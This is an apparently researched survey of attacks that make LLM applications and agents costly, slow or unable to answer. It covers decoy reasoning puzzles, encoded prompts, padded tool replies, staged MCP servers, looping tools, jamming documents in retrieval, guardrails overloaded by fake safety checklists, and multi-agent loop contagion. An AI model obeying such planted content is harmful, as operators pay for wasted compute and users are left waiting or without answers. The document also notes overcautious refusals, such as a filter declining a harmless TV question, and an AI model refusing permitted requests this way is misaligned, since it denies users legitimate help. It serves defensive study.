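The attack also works through images, though far more weakly. Kumar and colleagues assembled 15 plain images of fruit, cars, animals and the like, and 15 with added material for the model to work through, including facts in Swahili and scenes to interpret. When asked what a person should know about an apple, GPT-5 used 576 reasoning tokens with a plain image and 1,664 with one that had added material. For a cat, the count rose from 704 to 1,408.

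These increases of 2.9 and 2 times amount to about 1,100 and 700 tokens. Some of the increase may have nothing to do with a decoy, since a poster covered in text contains more to read than a photograph. The cat answers also differed more than "about the same" suggests. The plain photograph led to advice on care, while the poster led to facts about bones and eyesight, though both answers were harmless and correct.

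The latest revision of the paper also tests the attack on three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Each task was to build a small Python application, such as a blackjack game. The researchers planted puzzles, mostly Markov decision processes, in README files, source code files and skill files, which contain instructions for carrying out a procedure. They prepared 30 altered samples for each type of file and 90 unaltered samples for comparison.

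The paper's abstract reports a 17-fold increase for this experiment, but the results table, introduction and conclusion all give 12.7-fold. The lower figure is the one to use because it matches the reported measurements.

The agents sometimes wrote an extra program to solve the puzzle instead of reasoning through it. A developer reviewing the agent's changes could notice a script for Markov decision processes in a blackjack project, but solving the puzzle in hidden reasoning adds no files or code for the developer to notice.

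### Do newer models resist better?

A newer model might be better at telling the user's question from an unrelated puzzle, but it might also follow planted instructions more thoroughly or reason longer about everything. The results for OpenAI's models show no steady trend in either direction.

o1, the oldest of them, used more than 7,000 reasoning tokens under attack on all three sets of questions in the table, and no later OpenAI model reached that level. From o3-mini to GPT-5, however, the count on FreshQA rose from 2,180 to 3,610. The paper's text puts this increase at 1.3 times, but its own numbers give about 1.7. On the murder mysteries, the count rose from 4,920 to 5,770, and on SQuAD it fell from 4,900 to 2,940. The comparison also mixes age with size, because o3-mini is a small model and GPT-5 was a flagship.

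The latest revision extends the comparison across generations up to Claude Fable 5, but does not include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Operators who use those models would have to run their own tests. The mixed results among OpenAI's models are a reason not to assume that an upgrade solves the problem.

### Hiding the work inside the text itself

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival attack in *ExtendAttack*, object that OverThink's decoy problems work only when an application retrieves outside text and are easy to detect because their form is fixed. They also report that a strong model may dismiss the decoy as irrelevant, while a weaker one may become so distracted by it that it answers the real question wrongly.

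Their alternative disguises part of the request so that the model has to decode it before it can begin. Computers store each letter as a number, and the attack writes some of those numbers in unusual bases. The letter "d", for example, is stored as 100, which is 1210 in base 4 (1×64 + 2×16 + 1×4 + 0 = 100). The attack picks a new base at random for each letter, so the model can't reuse one conversion. A note in the prompt explains the code.

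The attack depends on the note. Without it, Qwen3-32B tended to guess the disguised words from their surroundings, much as a person reads a word with a missing letter. Its output on one set of programming tasks fell from 7,739 tokens to 5,347, and its accuracy fell from 63.3 to 58.7 percent. The output stopped growing once the attack encoded more than half of the eligible characters.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two attacks on four models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the average output length and accuracy were:

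| Model | No attack | OverThink | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 769 tokens, 97.6% | 951 tokens, 97.0% | 2,153 tokens, 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 839 tokens, 97.0% | 9,200 tokens, 95.7% | 2,999 tokens, 96.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,823 tokens, 97.0% | 8,988 tokens, 73.8% | 5,266 tokens, 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,413 tokens, 97.6% | 7,540 tokens, 65.9% | 5,535 tokens, 97.6% |

The o3 row supports the claim that a strong model can ignore a decoy, and the rows for the two open models support the claim about accuracy. On a harder set of programming tasks, OverThink also cut QwQ-32B's accuracy from 63.3 to 15.3 percent. But the o3-mini row contradicts both claims. OverThink increased that model's output elevenfold and lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, while ExtendAttack increased its output less than fourfold.

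ExtendAttack lengthened output proportionally less on problems where models already reason at length. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, o3's output rose by about a third, from 9,992 to 13,630 tokens. That is still more than twice as many added tokens as on HumanEval.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The preprint of *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a 2.5-fold increase for o3 on HumanEval, compared with 2.8-fold in the published version. The preprint also reported that the attack raised o3-mini's accuracy on the harder programming tasks from 68.7 to 71.3 percent, while the published version reports a fall from 71.3 to 69.3 percent.

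### How far the criticism holds

Kumar and colleagues do not cite ExtendAttack, but several of their results bear on its objections. Zhu and colleagues tested only the general passage, in programming and mathematics tasks where unrelated retrieved text is plainly out of place. A tailored passage partly answers the objection that decoys are easy to spot, although on o1 it produced less than half as many extra tokens as the general one. The tests on coding agents put decoys in files that an agent has good reason to read. GPT-5, which is newer than o3, still used 20 times its normal reasoning on SQuAD with almost no loss of accuracy.

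The objection about retrieval is true but matters little here, because any attacker who plants text on web pages depends on retrieval. For that attacker, ExtendAttack is the less proven method. Zhu and colleagues propose encoding parts of a public wiki or document, but in their experiments they disguised the prompt itself. In the preprint, they explain that they chose characters to suit each task, such as the letters in a function's name. Someone who alters a web page doesn't see the user's question, so they can't be sure that the answer will depend on the disguised words.

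Encoded text is also conspicuous. Visitors would see strings of numbers in the middle of a sentence, and a simple pattern search could find them until the attacker changed the format. A decoy problem is written in ordinary language, and the three guardrails that Kumar and colleagues tried did not flag it.

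## How can a tool's replies multiply the cost of an agent's session?

OverThink lengthens the model's reasoning in a single call. An agent makes many calls, and the operator pays for earlier tool replies again with each call, so a long reply early in a session costs far more than the same reply near the end.

### The session-cost formula

Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose an agent calls the model *N* times. The initial prompt (the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's task) has *P* tokens, and every tool reply has *T* tokens. The input to the first call is *P* tokens. The agent then uses a tool, so the input to the second call is *P* + *T*. The third call takes *P* + 2*T*, and the last takes *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. The sum over all the calls is

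total input = *N*·*P* + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1))·*T* = *N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*.

For an initial prompt of 2,000 tokens and replies of 5,000 tokens, about two average web pages each, the formula gives:

| Calls | Input to the last call | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 47,000 | 245,000 |
| 20 | 97,000 | 990,000 |
| 40 | 197,000 | 3,980,000 |

Doubling the number of calls from 10 to 20 quadruples the total token count, while doubling the length of the replies only about doubles it. An attacker therefore gains more by prolonging the session than by padding each reply. Padding also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. In a 20-call session, 1,000 extra tokens in the first reply add 19,000 to the total, while the same padding in the last reply adds 1,000.

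The context window does little to limit this growth. GPT-6 Astra accepts 922,000 input tokens, and the agent in this example would reach that limit only at call 185, after using about 85 million input tokens in total.

Caching helps more. If all the repeated text in the 20-call session came from the cache at a tenth of the normal rate, the operator would pay the full rate on 97,000 tokens and the lower rate on 893,000. Before the charge for storing the text, the input would cost as much as 186,000 uncached tokens, a saving of about four-fifths. The number of cached tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls.

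The formula leaves out the model's own output, which usually becomes part of the conversation too. It also applies to harmless sessions. An agent that reads 19 long pages because the task requires them uses the same 990,000 tokens. An attacker has to add text or calls that the task doesn't need.

### An approved service with malicious replies

In *Persistent Billable State*, the attacker controls the replies of a remote service that the operator has already approved. In the paper's example, a user asks for a report on data breaches, and the agent queries a document search tool. The attacker's reply contains a lot of filler and indicates that there are more matches on the next page. The agent requests that page, and the next reply does the same.

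An attacker can raise the bill in three ways, through larger inputs, longer outputs or more turns. Zhang and colleagues built six attacks from these. The simplest returns a similar amount of padding each time, along with a prompt to call the tool again. The second varies the format and length of the padding so that a filter can't detect it by looking for repeated text. The third starts with small replies and enlarges them once the session looks routine. The fourth enlarges them on a fixed schedule while reporting that the results are still too uncertain to use. The fifth prompts the model to write long analyses, and the sixth passes the agent among three tools on the same server. The sixth also changes the tools' descriptions, so the attacker needs more access than control of the replies.

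In a small test, padding in a tool's replies came back in later inputs. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to retrieve a three-page document, and the researchers added 400 tokens of padding to some replies. When they padded only the first reply, the next three calls each had 404 to 407 more input tokens than in a harmless session. When they padded every reply, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens, as the formula predicts. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, but the researchers excluded two from the token comparison because of unexplained jumps in the reported counts.

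The main experiment had 243 sessions, 208 with an attack and 35 without, on six model families: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-235B, Mistral-Large, Nemotron-120B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The highest amplification factor was 14,293. This factor is relative to the input to the session's first call, not to a normal session. Even a harmless session scores at least as high as its number of calls, because each call resends the initial prompt. The 20-call example above would score 495 without an attack.

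A short initial prompt also inflates this measure. With replies of 5,000 tokens, a session that starts with 2,000 tokens takes 108 calls to pass a ratio of 14,293, while one that starts with 100 tokens takes 25.

Results varied widely between models and between runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest attack ended within two turns in all nine runs, with an average amplification of 22.6, while the version that started small averaged 386. Across the models and attacks, amplification rose with the number of turns the agent completed. When the researchers cut the recorded sessions off after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less susceptible groups of models shrank from a factor of 4 to about 1.5. Much of the apparent difference in susceptibility may therefore come from how long the agents keep going.

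Two further experiments compared whole sessions and found much smaller effects. In one, agents repeated 12 tasks through two model providers, Groq and Mistral, under three policies that kept every earlier reply in full, deleted earlier replies, or replaced them with short summaries. On tasks whose replies carried extra material, keeping everything raised the mean cost, after accounting for caching, by 21.2 to 35.9 percent, depending on the provider and the alternative policy. Deletion is a poor remedy, however, because on tasks that required earlier records it left only 2 of 12 successful with each provider.

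In the other experiment, attacked and harmless sessions ran for exactly four turns. The simplest attack raised the cost by 25 percent on Groq and 31 percent on Mistral. The attack that started small cost 12 percent less than the harmless session on Groq and about the same on Mistral, since it had little time to grow. Operators of short, cached sessions can expect increases closer to these than to 14,293. The danger is in sessions an attacker can prolong. In the main experiment, the most expensive session reached $3.40 at list prices.

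### Withholding the result until the agent has done more work

A malicious server can also make the agent generate long text before the server returns a result. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turn a harmless MCP server into a malicious one by changing only its text and the order of its replies. The altered server presents the tool as a procedure with several steps, each of which requires the model to include a long list of filler in its request. If the model shortens the list, the server requests the full list again. After the last step, the server returns the original result unchanged, so the agent can still answer the user correctly.

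A procedure with many steps gets around the limit on a single response. If the model can generate at most *M* tokens per call, a decoy problem that it solves in one call can use at most *M* output tokens, but a procedure with *n* steps can use up to *n*·*M*. The researchers set *M* to 16,384, and their attack usually produced between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per query.

The experiment ran six models on 464 queries, each of which needed one tool. The baseline was the same query with the unaltered server. Mistral-Large had the largest relative increase, from 87 output tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. Seed-32B had the smallest, from 1,298 to 85,037, a factor of about 66. Seed-32B generated more tokens under attack than Mistral-Large, but its factor is smaller because it normally writes more.

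An automated search refined the wording of the server's messages, but most of the extra length came from the procedure itself. On one of the two sets of queries, a hand-written version already made Qwen-3-32B generate 37,425 tokens, compared with 638 normally. The search raised that to 65,273 and increased the share of queries on which the attack worked and the answer was correct from 51 to 81 percent. Without an attack, the model answered 95 percent correctly, so the attack noticeably increased the number of failed tasks. Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 98 to 96 percent.

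The long sessions also took up hardware capacity. During the attack, an unrelated workload on the test machine ran at about half its normal speed, and energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens, which understates the bill if the lists stay in the conversation. Suppose the agent makes six tool calls with 10,000 tokens of filler each and then answers. Over the seven model calls, it generates 60,000 tokens of filler and reads 210,000 as input.

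The experiment ran in a simulator with pre-set tool results, where the model could do little except write out the lists. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar procedure on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with commercial models and real billing. The attacker publishes a skill (a set of instructions with a small program attached), which the user installs. The program releases the requested data only after several rounds of supposed verification.

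OpenClaw can run programs, and the models used this to avoid most of the writing. In the most demanding version, the skill required five lists of 2,000 numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro began by writing out parts of the lists, then switched to a script, and generated only 1,273 output tokens in the whole session. Most of the increase came from input, because every extra round resent OpenClaw's long instructions and the growing conversation:

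| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens under attack | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4× |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1× |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. Zhang and colleagues cite the six- to sevenfold increase reported in the first version. The normal requests are typical uses of the assistant and do not repeat the attacked task step by step, so the multiples compare an attacked request with ordinary use.

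More than 90 percent of the input in the most demanding version came from the cache, so it cost less than you would expect from the token counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the most tokens of the three models in that version and never returned the expected result, so the operator would have paid for a session that was useless to the user.

The contrast with the simulator matters more than either peak. Many coding agents and assistants can write a script, which lets them meet a long, mechanical demand cheaply. A script doesn't reduce the cost of the extra calls, because each one still sends the conversation again.

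### Tools that send an agent in circles

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 simple tools of their own to an agent's normal collection. These tools made the agent repeat calls without giving it a hidden result to wait for. Some require repeated checks. Others divide the work into stages such as analysis and validation, and the last stage sends the agent back to the first. A third group adds side tasks, such as testing unusual cases or considering other approaches. Each request looks like ordinary diligence, so a monitor that judges one call at a time may find nothing wrong.

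The researchers first used Qwen-Code, a coding agent, on seven programming problems that all the models could solve under normal conditions. The baseline was the same agent on the same problems without the 14 tools. The counts include both input and output:

| Model | Average tokens, normal tools | With the 14 added tools | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× |
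| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× |

MiniMax-M2 had the largest multiple, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times as many tokens as normal. The system stopped several sessions without an answer when they ran out of budget. Sessions could run for up to 1,000 turns, so a tighter limit would lower the multiples and possibly leave more tasks unfinished.

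In a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and tool use, the largest increase was 14.6-fold. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On graduate-level science questions, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 11 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three models fell below 10 percent accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that programming gives the malicious tools more opportunities because the agent has to check its work repeatedly, and that forced revisions can also break a correct solution.

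Suppressing words that tend to prolong a model's reasoning did not stop the loops, because the cost came from the number of calls. Adding normal tools to the malicious ones often made things worse. For GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, the increase was 7.6-fold with the malicious tools alone and 14.6-fold with 100 normal tools added. The researchers attribute this to normal calls breaking up the repetition and adding more text to the conversation.

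This attacker must get the operator to install new tools, which is harder than tampering with the replies of a service already in use. Once installed, the tools are hard to tell from legitimate ones. *OverServe* (2026), on attacks that pair a tool with a matching prompt, uses automated reviewers to screen the tool's code. The reviewers' instructions treat it as normal for a tool to recommend fixing a problem with other tools and then checking again. Legitimate software gives such advice too, and an agent that follows it can end up in a loop. Lee and colleagues also saw agents enter long loops on very hard programming problems without any attack.

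### A web page that lengthens every later step

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) combines retained replies with the longer reasoning that OverThink causes. The attacker places a short piece of text in the agent's instructions, or in something the agent reads, to get it to open a page that the attacker controls. The page contains a demanding problem and a general instruction to reason at length. Both remain in the conversation after the agent leaves the page, so the instruction can lengthen the model's reasoning at every later step of the task.

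The researchers tested shopping, email and operating-system agents. They compared each agent under attack with the same agent without an attack, and counted only the reasoning visible in the agent's steps. With Llama-3.1-70B, a shopping task took 325 seconds instead of 30 and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, while accuracy stayed at about 95 percent. The largest increase for this version of the attack was 10.8-fold, with the operating-system agent.

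Those results apply only after the agent has opened the page. When the researchers had full access to the model's internals, their text got the agent to open it in 89 to 95 percent of cases, although the rate was 74 percent in a separate test with the same shopping agent and model. Most attackers would have access only through the provider's interface. With that access, the rate was between 39 and 58 percent, in a test on the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper estimates the whole attack's success rate by multiplying this rate by the share of runs in which the page then takes effect. For the GPT-3.5 shopping agent, that gives 58 percent of 82 percent, or about 48 percent.

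### Why the multiples cannot be ranked

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Tokens counted | Baseline | Highest multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | Replies of an approved service | All input in the session | First call of the same session | 14,293× |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | An MCP server | Output | Same query, unaltered server | 658× |
| *Overthinking Loops* | 14 added tools | Input and output | Same problem, normal tools | 142× (average over seven problems) |
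| *Clawdrain* | An installed skill | All input in the session | Typical requests to the same agent | 16.4× |
| *OTora* | A short trigger text and a web page | Visible reasoning | Same agent, no attack | 10.8× |

A session's cost multiple depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose a task normally takes 4 calls, with the same 2,000-token prompt and 5,000-token replies as before, and the model writes 200 tokens per call. If an attacker stretches the task to 20 calls, total input rises from 38,000 tokens to 990,000. The amplification is 495 relative to the session's first call, but relative to the normal session it is 26 for input and only 5 for output.

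The experiments also used different models, tasks and limits on session length. Zhang and colleagues do not use *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Overthinking Loops* as baselines for their attack because of such differences and because the original code for both is unavailable. To compare the attacks, an operator would have to run them on the same agent and record the total cost of each session with and without the attack.

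### Using an agent to do the attacker's work

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes the agent work for the attacker while trying to keep the extra cost low enough to escape notice. The researchers built an MCP tool that performs its advertised function but sometimes contacts the attacker's server, which sends back a task. The tool includes the task in its reply to the agent. The agent treats the task as part of its job and passes the answer along in its next call to the tool. The tool forwards that answer to the attacker and returns the result the agent originally requested.

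The researchers tried this with models from four families and with agents that ran locally, in the cloud or partly in both. The stolen work was answering multiple-choice exam questions. The agents did the extra task in 77 percent of attempts on average, and each task used about 19 percent as many tokens as a normal request.

Whole sessions did not always use more tokens. With DeepSeek on a set of general assistant tasks, the average rose from 113,906 tokens to 123,627, but with Gemini it fell from 78,106 to 71,965, apparently because the interruption changed the steps the agent took. The average delay was about three seconds, and normal sessions can vary by minutes, so an operator who looks only at totals would be unlikely to notice the theft. Someone who read the tool replies would find exam questions in the middle of an unrelated task.

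The attacker gets poor value from this method. Much of the cost comes from resending the user's conversation, which doesn't help the attacker. The models also scored lower than their published results on the same exam, with DeepSeek answering 68 percent correctly, compared with 87 percent, and Gemini 44 percent, compared with 83. The operator therefore loses more than the attacker gains, and the attack is worthwhile only because someone else pays for it.

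### When an agent keeps more than text

Agents also keep files and other data, which can fill a machine's memory or disk. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built AgentDoS, a tool that looks for flaws that let this happen. It reads an agent's source code to find which operations store data and when the agent deletes that data. A language model then writes requests that trigger those operations, and the tool revises the requests until the agent stops responding or the attempt fails. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Fifteen of them have received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

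Some data lasts for one exchange, some until the chat session ends, and some indefinitely. An attacker has to use a single request to exhaust resources with the first kind, such as a request to load a huge file, but can build up the other two gradually. Tool replies kept in a conversation are the second kind, since they usually stop costing money when the session ends.

One of the agents limited each session to about ten exchanges and each download to 30 seconds, long enough to fetch a file of roughly 300 megabytes, but it never deleted the files. An attacker could eventually fill the disk by opening many sessions that each stayed within both limits. Luo and colleagues attribute such flaws partly to developers keeping most intermediate data because they can't predict which of it an agent will need. Operators have the same reason to keep old tool replies.

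In these tests, the attacker typed requests directly into the agent's public web interface. A planted page that led an agent to download large files might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test this.

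## How can planted content make an application slow or unable to answer?

Planted text can leave the user waiting or without an answer, whether or not it also raises the operator's bill. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, listed several ways in which text on a web page could disrupt an application. The text could stop the model from producing anything useful, block one capability such as a particular tool, corrupt the model's searches or their results, or make the model unusually slow.

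They suggested that an attacker could slow a model down by telling it to do a time-consuming task in the background. Limiting the length of chats or inputs might not help, they argued, because a short text can describe a long loop. They considered corrupted searches more dangerous than a complete failure because the chatbot still replies, but with made-up content. They also noted that the attacker's target might be the service and not the user.

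### One document that blocks an answer

Many applications search a collection of documents, such as customer reviews or company files. An embedding model converts each document and each question into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The application then gives the LLM the few documents closest to the question.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that adding one "blocker" document to the collection can stop the application from answering a chosen question, an attack they call jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. The attacker can't remove anyone else's documents, so the text containing the answer usually still reaches the model.

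The first part of a blocker is the target question, so the document closely matches it. In the tests, the application retrieved the blocker for its own question more than 97 percent of the time and never for a different question. The second part leads the model to decline to answer, on the grounds that it lacks information or that the answer could be harmful or misleading.

For the second part, the researchers used a plain instruction, a passage by a second LLM that made the answer seem unavailable, or text found by an automated search. The search started with 50 meaningless tokens and changed one at a time. In each round, it tried 32 replacements, put the question to the application with each one, and kept the replacement that brought the reply closest to a refusal. Producing one blocker took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the application. The operator of a live service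 could notice that much repetition.

The researchers counted a question as jammed if the application answered it before they added the blocker but not afterwards. They used 100 questions from each of two collections, one of Wikipedia articles and one of web pages. On six small open models, the search-based blockers jammed 28 to 73 percent of the questions, depending on the model, the collection and the type of refusal. Llama-2-7B was the easiest to jam overall (58 to 72 percent) and Mistral-7B the hardest (28 to 45 percent). Plain instructions varied more, jamming 90 percent of the questions in some tests but 5 percent in one test on Mistral.

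Larger models were harder to jam. Blockers tuned on the small models jammed at most 13 percent of questions on eight larger ones, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Blockers tuned directly on the target model jammed three of ten questions each on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten on GPT-4o. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, and the models all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could jam a current model.

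The attacker also has to predict the wording of the question. When another LLM rephrased the questions, the application still retrieved most of the blockers, but the jamming rate fell to 16 percent or less. Jamming therefore works best against questions with standard wording, such as those in a compliance questionnaire. Retrieving ten documents instead of five also weakened the attack, reducing the jamming rate from 66 to 51 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 39 to 26 percent on Vicuna-7B.

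*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a more recent attack that also needs only one document but aims for a wrong answer. The planted passage names the correct answer, denies it and argues that a different one is right. A user can check a wrong answer against another source, whereas a refusal, as Shafran and colleagues point out, gives the user nothing to check.

### Making a safety check refuse harmless content

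Attackers can exploit a model's caution to jam it. Shafran and colleagues compared three models with about 7 billion parameters on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of safety and reliability. Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy and was also the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but a model that declines whenever an answer might be harmful gives an attacker one more way to trigger a refusal.

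Such refusals also happen without an attack. In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit material. A user who has seen refusals like this has little reason to suspect planted text.

Attackers can also make guardrails reject legitimate requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes doing this with either adversarial text in the prompt or poisoned training data. According to the paper, inspecting the user's client software and configuration files can remove the threat. This suggests that the attacker needs access to those files, which is harder to get than the ability to post a comment.

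Coding agents are easier to reach because they read files written by strangers. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose model rates the security risk of each action it proposes. With clean files, the model never gave a high rating. When the researchers planted text in a README or configuration file, the model rated some legitimate actions as medium or high risk, which could block ordinary development work.

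### Overloading the guardrail

*From Shield to Target* shows that planted text can make a guardrail too slow to be useful. Many agents now use a guardrail, an LLM that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail reads the user's request, the content the agent has fetched and the proposed action, then writes an analysis that ends in "allow" or "block". The agent has to wait for the verdict, so a slow guardrail delays the task even if the agent's own model ignores the planted text.

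Decoy problems do little to slow a guardrail, because it inspects the puzzle instead of solving it. Six earlier attacks, including OverThink and ReasoningBomb, lengthened the analysis by only 11 to 20 percent when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the guardrail.

The researchers instead planted text that looked like an elaborate safety checklist. The guardrail treated the checklist as part of its own procedure and filled it in at length, which made its analysis 27.7 times as long. Compared with harmless text of the same length, the increase was between 13 and 63 times across eight models. The researchers tuned the text on one of the eight, an open 8-billion-parameter guardrail, and reused it on the others.

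They then adapted the attack to four kinds of agent:

| Agent | Location of the planted text | Average effect on the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Web agent | Hidden part of a web page | From 1.28 to 35.28 seconds per step |
| Coding agent | README, configuration file or code comment | 25.9, 11.9 or 5.5 times as many tokens |
| Desktop agent | Files, command output or text on the screen | From 12.4 to 178.6 seconds per action |
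| Group of agents | Tool replies, messages between agents or shared memory | 10.3, 8.0 or 3.3 times as long |

In the worst case, one check in the group of agents took 730.8 seconds, 148 times the baseline. On the web agent's checkout task, the guardrail took almost 22 minutes for 15 steps.

The web result, measured on GPT-4o mini, depends heavily on the model. The same text slowed DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 6.9 and Qwen3.5-9B, the model the text was tuned on, by only 2.8. The desktop result needs more than planted text. That guardrail normally stops after a short verdict, but the researchers forced it to continue, which an outsider who can only edit a file could not do.

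The README result matters most to operators of coding agents. The paper estimates that planted text in a README would raise the guardrail's total time on a typical task from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. The agent tends to read the README early, so the text is present for every later check. The text also stays in the repository, where it can slow other developers' agents.

Operators can set a time limit on each check, but they then have to choose whether a timeout blocks the action, which can cause a denial of service, or allows it, which can leave a gap in security. The researchers tried a 30-second limit on ten shopping tasks, five of which the web agent completed when there was no attack. When a timeout meant "block", the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. When a timeout meant "allow", the agent completed six tasks but submitted a payment without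 a safety review.

### Loops and malfunctions

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat an action until they ran out of steps, or do something irrelevant to the task. They measured the attacks' success by the share of tasks the agent failed to complete. The agent judged whether it had finished, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements.

In 144 simulated test cases, an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3 percent of the time without an attack. Text intended to cause a loop raised this to 59.4 percent, and text that called for an irrelevant action raised it to 26.4 percent. The loop attack raised the failure rate from 9.1 to 32.1 percent with GPT-4 and from 10.5 to 88.1 percent with Claude 2.

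In all these tests, the researchers put the text into the user's own instruction. Planting it in external content worked less well. They built a working email agent and an agent for analysing data files. A received email trapped the email agent in a loop in 20 percent of cases and led it to take an irrelevant action in 60 percent. Text in a data file never disrupted the data agent. The researchers suggest an email agent is more sensitive because its job is to read messages and act on them, while the data agent concentrates on numbers.

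The data agent could still pass the attack on. When an attacker-controlled data agent sent its results to the email agent, the email agent fell into a loop in 80 percent of cases. An operator who runs several agents therefore can't assume that text is safe just because it comes from one of them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed text that makes an agent keep producing the same useless response and pass the text to the agents it communicates with, which then do the same. The researchers measured the share of agents that became blocked and the number of turns before that share peaked.

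The tests covered groups of agents built with two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, using four models. On average, the attack blocked between 63 and 100 percent of the agents in groups of three, and between 30 and 92 percent in groups of ten. When each agent could talk only to certain others, the share was between 57 and 98 percent. The attack peaked fastest, after about four turns, when one central agent was connected to all the others.

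*CORBA* compared its attack text with the older loop instruction from *Breaking Agents*, extended with a request to spread it. The *CORBA* text usually blocked more agents, but in AutoGen groups of five agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo, it blocked 22 percent and the loop instruction blocked 74 percent.

In the *CORBA* experiments, the researchers gave the text directly to one agent, so the experiments don't show how often a web page or email could infect that agent. The results of 20 percent and zero in *Breaking Agents* suggest that this step could often fail. Both studies used models that are now old.

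### How one long generation delays other people's requests

If a server handles one request at a time, any request that arrives during a long generation, however short, has to wait until that generation finishes. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. *Clairvoyant* (2026) explains it with the example of a small model running on a single Apple computer.

Larger services usually avoid this through continuous batching. The server works on many requests together, generating one token for each at every step, and lets a new request join as soon as there is room. A long generation then takes up one place in the batch rather than the whole server.

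*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran 40 short requests alone and then alongside eight requests of 800 tokens each. The long requests slowed the typical short one by 2 to 7 percent. Reasoning models often generate far more than 800 tokens, but *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with prompts designed to keep a model generating for as long as possible. Even when these prompts made up half to three-quarters of requests, other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token, and later tokens arrived about 7 percent more slowly.

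These results seem to conflict with ThinkTrap, in which a few prompts a minute increased the wait for the first token up to 100-fold. Memory could explain the difference. For each request in progress, the server keeps a record of the tokens processed so far, called the KV cache, in the memory of its graphics processors, and this record grows with each token. While there is spare memory and a free place in the batch, other users hardly notice a long generation. When the memory is full, the next request has to wait, and in a strict queue so do all the requests behind it, even those that would fit. The server may also remove a running request and redo part of the work later. In the ThinkTrap test, the processors did reach their memory limits.

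Wang and colleagues built an attack that fills the memory, and it made the wait for the first token up to 742 times as long. They timed their prompts by estimating how full the memory was from how fast the server generated tokens. Someone who plants text on a page can't control the timing in this way, but a popular page could still worsen delays on a server that is already close to its limit.

A shared guardrail can create a queue even if the main model's server has none. *From Shield to Target* reports a test in which four agents shared a guardrail that handled one check at a time. Planted text kept it busy with one agent's check for more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the group's throughput fell by 23.3 percent. Continuous batching of the checks would probably have avoided most of that wait.

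A software flaw can also delay everyone's requests. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes one that lets a single request repeatedly interrupt the program that schedules all the others. The graphics processors are fully busy during an ordinary queue but not during this slowdown, so operators can check processor usage to tell the two apart. They would need to fix the software, since the usual remedies for queues don't address the flaw.

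### What users notice and what looks like an ordinary fault

Users notice most of these effects but can rarely identify the cause:

| Attack | What the user notices | Ordinary fault with the same symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning or an overloaded guardrail | A longer wait | A difficult request or a busy service |
| Jamming | A reply that the information is missing | A gap in the document collection |
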